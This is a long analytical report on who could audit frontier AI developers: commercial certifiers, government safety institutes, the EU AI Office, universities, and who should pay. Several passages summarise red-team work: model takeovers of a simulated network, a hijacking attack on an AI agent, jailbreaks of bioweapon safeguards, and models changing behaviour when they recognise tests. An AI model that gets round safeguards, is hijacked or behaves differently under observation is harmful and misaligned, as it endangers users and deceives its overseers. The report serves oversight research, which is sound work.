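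The importance of this dependence also varies with the purpose of a test. A developer that privately asks whether its model can hack a bank has good reason to want a true answer, because it may be about to sell the model to millions of people. These firms can therefore stay in business by being accurate. When the result will be public, the developer has more reason to want a reassuring one, and a firm with so few clients will find that hard to ignore.

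Their work can also go wrong. ITPro has named Irregular as the source of the "misconfigurations" that led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Auditors who want rules for auditors

In November 2026 people from two certification firms argued that the White House Accord needs rules for auditors. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. An assessor might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers could mistake for a broad endorsement. It might also have helped design the controls it was judging. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, clear methods and independent review of assessors' work. She also wants the process to stay affordable for smaller developers.

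These are sensible proposals, but they would also help Schellman, which sells this kind of assurance and has already certified one of the accord's signatories. An established certifier has formal qualifications and outside quality reviews, which a young research group may lack. But Desai writes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. That is a reason not to rely on her own firm as the sole auditor. Her warning about narrow scope applies equally to the certificates Schellman issues.

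Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN makes a more commercial case, which Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) summarises as the claim that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, whom careless ones would otherwise undercut. The economics are plausible, because if a developer needs only to announce that it has hired an auditor, a firm that spends six months looking for problems will charge more than one that spends three weeks, and will probably deliver worse news.

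A-LIGN's survey of more than 1,000 business leaders gives this mixed support (A-LIGN, 2026). It found that 83% had seen clear differences in quality between audit providers, up from 72% a year earlier. But 60% said they would change auditors to get a better report, which suggests that companies do not always choose the cheapest auditor. The survey is partly marketing, and "quality" may mean different things to a company that wants to impress customers and a public that wants to hear about failures.

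A-LIGN also already gets business from official rules. The US Department of Defense requires many of its suppliers to meet a cybersecurity standard called CMMC, and authorised assessors check the more demanding cases. In February, A-LIGN (2026) reported "banner growth" in this business, with dozens of certifications complete and hundreds more in progress. Rules for AI auditors could bring it similar growth while protecting the public. But A-LIGN has an interest in rules that its existing staff can satisfy, and a qualification that experienced security auditors could easily pass might not show whether they can recognise a badly designed test of a frontier model.

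## Could government institutes act as auditors?

A government institute does not need a developer's fees, and it gains no sales from a favourable report. Several countries have set up institutes to test frontier models, and Britain's has a strong record. But testing a model is only part of auditing a company, and most of these bodies see unreleased models only because developers agree to show them. The European Commission is the main exception, as it has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026.

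### Three bodies with different jobs

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government's science and technology department that studies the risks of advanced AI and informs governments about them. It says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which is nearly two years of its current budget.

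The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified tests for national security risks, and helps industry write voluntary standards. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though NIST's website still uses the older abbreviation for some of its work.

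CAISI has a much smaller budget than its British counterpart, UK AISI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, while the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts it at $15 million. On either estimate, the American government spends about as much on CAISI as donors gave METR in 2024. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a congressman who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

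The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It is a regulator, whereas the other two are closer to laboratories. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and policy specialists. The Commission also advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety.

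| | UK AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Research and testing to inform governments | National security tests, voluntary standards and support for US industry | Enforcing the AI Act |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory if the Commission demands it |
| Agreements with developers | Early access to leading models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | A voluntary code of practice alongside the law |
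| Resources | £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff | $10–15 million a year | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them not technical |
| Publication | Publishes research and some test results, keeps much private | Stopped publishing its safety reports in 2026 | Must protect business secrets |

### Measuring how well two models can hack

UK AISI's tests of hacking ability show what a well-funded institute can do. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing and published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

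The institute tested Mythos Preview in two ways. The first was a set of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately flawed program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, becoming the first model to do so.

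Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But a single success shows that the model can do the task, which is usually what matters under a safety framework. The institute also noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-defended company.

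OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the attack. The institute also runs 95 narrower tasks at four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average, Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The gap between the first two is too small to mean much, but it is still useful to have two rivals' models compared on the same tests. METR has tried not to encourage such comparisons in its own work.

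The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI concluded from these results that hacking ability increasingly appears as a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently. No single developer was well placed to reach that conclusion. If UK AISI is right, a developer cannot avoid the risk just by not training its models to hack.

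The institute has also been open about its own mistakes. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the figure to 4.7 months. It then said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos*. In July it warned that tests run with little computing power could make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). CAISI would find such tests harder to fund because it has much less to spend.

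### Attacking OpenAI's safeguards

The institutes can also find weaknesses that a company has missed. In September 2025, OpenAI described two joint projects, one with each institute.

CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. It found two new flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. OpenAI at first thought its other defences made the flaws harmless. CAISI then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and its attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The project required expertise in both conventional hacking and how text can mislead a model, and few auditors have both.

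UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping anyone make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unusual access, including to prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for danger. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI made changes in response.

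This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that the cooperation worked, but it is plausible because a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product. UK AISI's later results also suggest that attackers still have an advantage over developers' safeguards. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that in the spring of 2026 its team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

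### Does anyone check the company?

These projects cover two parts of an audit well, namely repeating tests of dangerous capabilities and attacking safeguards. UK AISI also researches alignment, including whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. But a developer can cooperate fully with this work and still break its own rules. For example, a team attacking Anthropic's bioweapon filters in 2025 would have learned how strong they were, but probably not that they were missing from millions of contractors' chats, because it would have had no reason to try that route.

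Neither UK AISI's description of its work nor CAISI's official list of duties includes checking whether a company follows its safety framework. An institute would need release records, minutes of decisions and staff interviews to do that.

Accounts differ on how much of a developer's internal work UK AISI sees. The institute says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", while the New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their methods in general terms and withhold the details. METR's review of Claude Opus 4 showed that such details matter, since one follow-up question about training led Anthropic to revise its report.

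UK AISI also says its collaborations enable it to support companies' safety-related decisions. This is a good use of its expertise, but it would complicate an audit. If the institute had advised a company on its filters, it would be judging its own advice when it later audited them. Accounting firms and certifiers have rules against this, and a state auditor would need similar rules, perhaps requiring separate teams for advice and audits.

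Governments have an advantage in testing information security. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that specialises in electronic communications. People from such agencies know how a foreign state would try to steal a model's weights, and some have the security clearance to discuss it. A developer might be reluctant to let an intelligence agency probe its network, though, especially if it has customers abroad.

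Britain's 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to cases of AI agents going rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit could examine what people at a company did as well as what the model did. But the best-known incidents so far involved American companies, so the unit will need either their cooperation or legal powers over them.

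### What the Commission can demand

The EU has gone further than Britain or the United States in giving a public body auditing powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is meeting its legal obligations if the information the office has requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* page adds that the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and that developers who refuse access face fines.

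Most leading developers have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to write a safety framework and follow it. The code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, so the AI Office has a legal reason to ask whether a company has followed its framework.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and for every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It can set a deadline and specify how fast the model must run during the tests. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the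 evaluators do, which keeps the test questions secret from the developer.

Outside experts may do the work on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can invite applications and keep a standing list of approved experts, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must assess whether an expert can keep information secure. To judge independence, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with the developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with that developer or any other in at least the past 12 months.

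A recent contract with a developer does not automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the Commission might struggle to find experienced people, because Apollo charges developers for its work, Accenture sells Anthropic's products, and METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission appoints the expert. The developer can object and present evidence that the expert is not independent, but the Commission decides. An evaluator that wanted more of this work would therefore have to satisfy the Commission, not the company it was examining.

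The Commission can also act on what it learns. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the law. METR can publish its disagreement with a company but cannot delay a release.

These powers have limits. The AI Office can evaluate a model only for a reason given in the Act, so the process is closer to an investigation than to a yearly audit. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it is less clear how far the power extends to models that a developer uses only internally, which were the subject of METR's report on rogue deployments. The Commission must also give a company at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before fining it, and a frontier model can change considerably in that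 time.

The AI Office's technical ability is a separate question. UK AISI has published results that other experts can criticise, and in April it got access to Mythos Preview without any legal power, while the Commission did not get access. The Commission's new rules, which did not apply until four months later, could give it access in similar cases in future, but it would still need people who know what to do with a model's weights.

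### Washington takes closer control

A government can quickly change an auditor's purpose, as the history of the American institute shows. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) noted that the full agreements were not public and that the announcement mentioned no consequences for a company that ignored the test results.

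In 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the US Department of Commerce announcement. A second renaming followed Trump's September 2026 order on terminology, which Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes.

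CAISI's new instructions matter more than its new names. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre's duties now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. A NIST slide presentation (2026) put the spread of AI through the American economy first on its list of the centre's priorities. As an auditor, the centre would have to criticise companies whose success it is supposed to promote.

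CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The Associated Press reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026 and that the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre. By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems.

In October the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally.

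Over the same period, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The group reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and its stated task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

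Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge makes model safety a matter of secrecy and pushes aside privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it badly needs.

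Both effects are possible. The public evidence so far concerns the chain of command, and none of it shows an altered test result. But outsiders need to be able to see that an auditor is independent. If CAISI reported that a leading American model was safe, readers would have good reason to ask whether it could have reported that the model was unsafe.

### Classified tests

The American government has also created a testing process that outsiders can hardly judge. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any compulsory licence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government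 secrets, decides which models qualify by testing their cyber abilities against a classified standard.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) suggests that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration completed its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

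Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the hacking skills the NSA fears most would help an enemy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as those run by MITRE, a nonprofit contractor. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict other work, so they do not rely on developers' money. The assessors could check the NSA's work without making the tests public, though they and the NSA would still depend on the same government.

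### Pay, home industry and silence

Public salaries make it hard for government institutes to hire people who could work for a developer. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions to work there. The institute's size shows that a government can recruit good people on these terms. But some call the job a temporary government "tour of duty", and a developer is an obvious next employer.

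Staff also move from AI developers to the institute. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead a governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics of METR object to much the same ties, but a government can at least impose strict rules on them. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value.

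The British government also wants the AI industry to prosper. The Treasury announced UK AISI's extra £120 million in the same package as £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. The package includes a new state laboratory for biological security, which will receive up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits go to the laboratory, not UK AISI, but they could be worth about three times the institute's annual budget. A minister who received an alarming report about either company would know that the laboratory depended on that company for free use of its models.

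Most frontier developers are American, so the same pressure would affect the three governments differently. American officials may be tempted to protect their own country's companies, and British officials to keep foreign investors happy. European officials have less to lose from criticising an American company, but the company could more easily dismiss their criticism as protectionism.

UK AISI's reluctance to publish is partly justified. Publishing exactly how its staff defeated a safeguard would help attackers, and telling the company first gives it time to fix the fault. But the institute could often publish how serious a weakness was, and whether the company had fixed it, without explaining the method. The New York Times reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Customers and investors therefore cannot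 rely on the institute's work as they would on a published audit.

### A check on the auditors

When a government institute stops reporting on its work, elected politicians can ask why, as Congress did with CAISI. They cannot force a good answer, but they control the institute's budget and can change its legal duties. Nobody has the same authority over METR or Accenture. Politicians can also make voluntary access a legal duty, as the EU has done. Companies could then no longer exclude the institute, as they can any private evaluator, but they might share less freely than OpenAI did when it gave UK AISI its prototypes.

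Some American officials seem to want the government to check private auditors rather than replace them. Kupor suggested in October that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He added that the government would not rely on companies' word that they had tested their products properly.

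This would suit the institutes' strengths, because they could repeat a few of an auditor's most important tests without examining every record at every company. CAISI would need far more money and more freedom to publish to do it credibly. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the count starts from its creation on 4 October, the deadline falls at the start of February 2027, a month after the accord's signatories are supposed to have hired their auditors.

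## Could universities or academic consortia do it?

Universities can rarely dismiss tenured professors, so one who wrote an unwelcome audit report would keep her job. Universities also employ biologists, lawyers, statisticians, security researchers and computer scientists. But no university or academic consortium appears to have audited a frontier developer, and none of the four outside assessors in ITPro's report on OpenAI is a university. Academics have mostly judged developers by grading what the companies publish.

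### Four possible arrangements

The simplest arrangement would be a contract with one university laboratory for one piece of work. A virology group, for example, could test whether a model gives useful help with dangerous experiments. The group would know the science better than almost any audit firm, but would probably have nobody who could check whether the company followed its release procedure.

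A standing consortium of universities could cover more areas than one university and share the cost of secure offices, lawyers and permanent staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia or subcontracting where a single auditor lacks some of the necessary expertise. The group includes researchers at Stanford, MIT, Oxford and Cambridge, but it expects private organisations, for-profit and nonprofit, to do the auditing.

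So far, universities have collaborated more on the rules for outside testing than on the testing itself. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton held a joint meeting on the subject with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* explains that people who test general-purpose AI do not yet have the reporting channels, legal protection and rewards that people who look for flaws in ordinary software have.

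A third possibility is an expert panel whose members change regularly, so that nobody gets too close to a company. The largest working example is the group behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The experts still had full discretion over the content, so governments can evidently convene such a group without controlling what it writes. But the group reviewed scientific evidence and did not inspect any company.

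Finally, individual academics could join an audit team for a year or two. Some already move between universities and government testing. For example, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, was a founding research director at UK AISI. This arrangement requires the least from a university, because the audit team supplies the secure offices and the staff who know how to check records.

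### Grading companies' promises

The most detailed study of what outsiders can learn from documents came from a nonprofit, not a university. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies. All six authors worked at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management.

They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two others reviewed it. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can identify exactly where they disagree.

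Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would have scored 54%. The paper describes its criteria as aspirational, so a low score does not mean a company fell below an accepted industry standard.

One criterion covered external audit:

| Company | Score | What the company promised |
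|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Annual external audits of compliance with its framework, plus outside advice on capability tests and safeguards |
| Anthropic | 75% | Roughly annual outside reviews, limited to whether it followed its procedures |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and stress tests of safeguards, but no audit of compliance with its framework |
| Cohere | 25% | Outside penetration testing and red-teaming |
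| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | 10% each | No concrete commitment to an audit |

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, earned 90% for promising annual audits. The score does not show whether any audit took place, how good the auditor was, or what it found. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so SaferAI was partly judging its own work.

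A company's conduct can be worse or better than its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. All 12 companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR the right to publish without the company's approval.

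The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters is a more serious example. Anthropic scored highest of the 12 companies for how it planned to treat risks, based on a version of its framework from May 2025, the month the gap began. Nobody could have found the missing filters by reading the framework more carefully. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a company with good practices and thin documents from one with detailed promises and poor follow-through.

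Reading documents can still uncover things an auditor should know. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, which the company left out of the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. An auditor who checked xAI only against its final framework would miss this.

The study also found that no company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. Without such targets, the accountants lack criteria for an opinion on safeguards. Academics could help write the targets without seeing anything confidential.

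### Grades from a panel of professors

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies twice a year. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers assessed nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. Six of the reviewers have university posts, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford.

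The Future of Life Institute gathered public material and companies' survey answers up to 3 June. Volunteer reviewers graded each area and decided for themselves how much weight to give the evidence. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The table shows the published overall results and the grades for governance and accountability, the area closest to an audit of the organisation.

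| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped to a C from a C+ (2.31) in the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but seven people's opinions cannot support a distinction that fine. The choice of evidence matters more. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind because they counted only written commitments in the frameworks. The panel also considered factors such as research and transparency, and ranked Google DeepMind clearly higher.

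The panel also relies partly on what companies choose to tell it. Only five of the eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025). The scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

The panel's judgments were better supported when it compared companies' current promises with their earlier ones. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with that finding. The panel also recommended independent audits for Google DeepMind and an auditing mechanism for Meta's framework, so its reviewers evidently do not regard their own grades as a substitute for audits.

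Some of the reviewers have strong public opinions. Krueger, a panel member, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". He may be right, and experts naturally form views on a subject they have studied for years. But a company that received a bad audit from him would cite that remark, much as METR's critics cite its connections.

### What universities would add

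Tenure would protect only some academic auditors. Two of the panel's seven members are assistant professors, who usually do not have tenure yet, and the doctoral students who do much of a laboratory's work never have it. If an audit's independence is supposed to depend on tenure, a tenured professor needs to lead it and sign the report.

Academics are also used to publishing what they find. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter complaining that AI companies' terms of use discouraged independent safety testing. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports that they wanted a "safe harbor", a promise that companies would not ban or sue people for responsible testing. Academic freedom let the signatories criticise the companies openly, but a university cannot stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

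Peer review would be most useful for improving the tests themselves. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Testing a whole system, or several AI agents working together, adds sources of variation to the results. Universities are well suited to this work because other researchers can repeat a published test and look for its flaws.

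Universities cover many disciplines, so they could also help assess social effects such as addiction to AI, in which neither METR nor SecureBio specialises. A psychology department would be better equipped than either to judge whether a developer had properly studied its chatbot's effects on vulnerable users.

### What would get in the way

Universities have far less computing power than the companies they would audit. According to Tech Policy Press, nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, and academics depend on corporate partnerships for the computing power they need, which influences their research questions. An auditor could run tests on the developer's machines, but would need a guarantee that the developer could not restrict computing time if the tests became inconvenient.

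Confidentiality would be harder to reconcile with academic careers. A doctoral student needs published papers, and a year spent on an audit she could not describe would leave a gap in her publication record. Technology may help with confidentiality in some tests. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. They ran a biology test inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can prove which code it has run. The enclave showed that it had run only the test code both sides had approved, and the test took less than two hours.

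With this method, a university could run a secret test on a secret model without either side handing anything over. But the trial used a public set of questions and GPT-2, a small and very old model that anyone can download. Even a full-scale version would not help an academic who needed to interview staff or search the company's records.

Academic work is also slow for a field in which an audit can go out of date within weeks. About two months after Stelling and colleagues' study, Anthropic replaced the framework they had graded. The AI Safety Index panel stopped collecting evidence in early June, so the grades released in July could not take account of that month's attack on Hugging Face. A university could publish an audit before sending it to a journal, but the audit would not yet have outside peer review when readers most needed it.

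Academics can have ties to the industry as close as those of other auditors. A professor may consult for a developer, own shares in one or rely on it for research money. Google funds doctoral fellowships, and Anthropic runs a fellowship programme for safety researchers. These programmes support useful work, but a university laboratory that hopes for funding next year has a reason to soften its criticism of the funder. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also warns about assessors who later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Tech Policy Press reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

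A cooling-off rule that barred auditors from working for a developer for two years might not bother a senior professor, but it could rule out many of the best jobs in the field for a student about to graduate. A strict rule might therefore leave the professor with nobody to run the tests. At a minimum, a university would need to disclose its funding from developers and keep anyone negotiating for a job with a company off that company's audit.

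Academic groups also lack experience of auditing organisations. The framework study and the AI Safety Index drew on documents and survey answers, and the *International AI Safety Report* drew on research. None of them required checking a company's internal records or interviewing its staff. Some business and law professors know how such investigations work, but AI researchers rarely have to do them.

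### Which tasks could academics lead?

Academics could lead the review of a company's tests for dangerous capabilities, especially in biology and chemistry, because universities have researchers who study whether such tests are valid. Specialist testers would still be needed to get the best performance out of the newest models.

Academics could also lead the assessment of the company's overall argument about risk, if other auditors established the facts first. Bengio's group has shown that academics can weigh evidence from many disciplines and agree on a text. A panel of tenured professors would have little to lose by telling a board that its argument was unsound.

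Most academics should advise on audits of alignment and safeguards rather than lead them. Some university groups do excellent research on these subjects, but few work regularly with unreleased models. For information security audits, academics could suggest new kinds of attack, but professional penetration testers should try to break in.

Academics should also act only as advisers when the question is whether the company followed its own procedures. They could help turn vague promises into criteria that an auditor can check. A university would have to hire experienced auditors to do the checking.

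## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Companies usually choose their own auditor, pay it and decide whether to hire it again. An auditor therefore risks losing the client by writing a harsh report and may attract more work by being lenient. Even without a bribe or a request to lie, it can please the client by skipping a question or calling a serious fault minor.

An evaluator that refuses payment still faces some of this pressure because it needs the developer's cooperation. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without a fee, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

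Developers also control how much time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

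### A trial with 473 factories

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on whether a different arrangement helps. It reports a randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the law there had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

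But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial ran through 2009 and 2010. For about half of the 473 plants, the researchers changed four things:

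1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. They sent staff from engineering colleges on unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

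The other plants kept the old system. To compare the two groups, the researchers also repeated readings at some of those plants near the end, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures also fell just below the limit, where a made-up number would pass without looking suspiciously low.

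| Result in the final audit season | Plant chose and paid | Assigned and centrally paid |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely put within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

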